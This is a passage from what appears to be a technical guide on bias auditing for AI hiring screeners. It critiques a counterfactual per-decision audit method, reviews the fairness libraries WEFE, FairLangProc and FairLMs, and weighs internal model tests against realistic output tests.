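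*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) tries to identify the individual decisions that bias changed. The method scores a person, replaces protected traits such as sex and race with those of the favoured group, and scores the person again. It counts a decision as harmful if the original score leads to rejection and the new one wouldn't. It needs only two queries per person and no access to the model's weights.

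Barach tested the method on classifiers he trained, using American census records and criminal justice data instead of résumés. In the census test, 0.9% of decisions were harmful. Reviewing the 5% of decisions whose scores changed most would find 55% of the harmful ones. But the method has already calculated both decisions for everyone, so an auditor could list the rejections that would change and find all the harmful decisions, as the method defines them, by reviewing 0.9% of cases.

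The method's automatic correction would cause a bigger problem. The method flagged 8.0% of census decisions, including approvals that made up 7.1% of all decisions. Reversing every flagged decision would cut the share of people approved from 12.8% to about 6.6%. The impact ratio for women would rise from 0.08 to 0.45, still far below 0.8, and much of that improvement would come from rejecting people the classifier had approved. If the replacement traits had been the favoured ones, few people should have lost an approval, so the method probably used the wrong comparison group for at least one trait, perhaps age.

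Barach advises sending flagged decisions to a person instead of changing them automatically. The invented employer could do this by rerunning rejected résumés with the gender cues swapped and sending recruiters any that get a different result. The recruiters would still need to judge the qualifications themselves, because the listed reasons may not explain the whole change in score. In Barach's worked example, they account for only 21.5 of the 38.1 points by which the score changed.

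### Software for an audit

WEFE, a free Python library, is useful for testing static word vectors. It offers WEAT, RNSB and several other measures, along with five correction methods (Badilla, Bravo-Marquez and colleagues, 2025, *WEFE*). The FCA pilot used it for WEAT and hard debiasing. WEFE doesn't yet support context-dependent vectors, so it could test an embedding trained on the employer's files but not the screener's own representations.

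FairLangProc covers more of the audit, including word probabilities, generated text and several ways of correcting a model. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues demonstrated it by training BERT on nine language tasks with and without eight corrections. They measured bias with only one WEAT, on gender, maths and arts. They describe the experiment as a proof of concept.

The averages in that experiment make one correction look better than it was. A method that spreads the model's attention over more words reduced the average effect size from 0.244 to 0.049. But the effect on one task was −0.762, a fairly strong association in the opposite direction, which cancelled out positive effects on other tasks. The average ignoring signs is 0.247, about the same as without correction. With eight words per list, effect sizes typically vary by about 0.5 by chance, so the experiment can't show which correction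 works best.

*FairLMs* (Zhang, Larionov and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer library that makes it easier to compare a model before and after correction. The library includes 33 bias measures, 14 corrections and 14 checks on the test data and scoring tools. Before running a test, it checks whether the user has the necessary access and data. It also records the settings so that a second test can use the same ones. For selection rates, Zhang and colleagues point to two older libraries, AIF360 and Fairlearn.

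None of these tools can choose the right groups, cues or thresholds for the invented employer. The papers on WEFE, FairLangProc and FairLMs don't describe tools for framing axes, so the auditor would need separate code for those.

### Whether internal tests are worth the cost

The main argument for internal tests is that no set of output tests can cover every prompt and résumé. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* found that gender, race and socioeconomic status affected how several models represented a user's expertise, even where the outputs showed no difference between groups. Those differences in representation might lead to different decisions on a new prompt.

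Better output tests can find many of the problems that internal tests find. Karvonen and Marks, for example, found bias by making their hiring prompts more realistic. Their work on the models' internals was most useful for correcting the bias afterwards. Internal tests require specialist staff and access to the model's weights.

There is also no agreed threshold at which a system fails an internal measure. The four-fifths rule has no equivalent for a probe's accuracy, or for the steering strength that reverses a decision, as in the mortgage study. The auditor has to choose and justify a standard, such as the effect of stating the applicant's gender.

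For most employers, an extra hour of work is better spent on realistic matched pairs than on a probe. Internal tests become worthwhile when the outputs fail for an unclear reason, or when one model will serve too many jobs and prompts to test them all. A vendor that sells the same screener to hundreds of employers has the second problem, and if it runs its own model, it has the weights that internal tests require.
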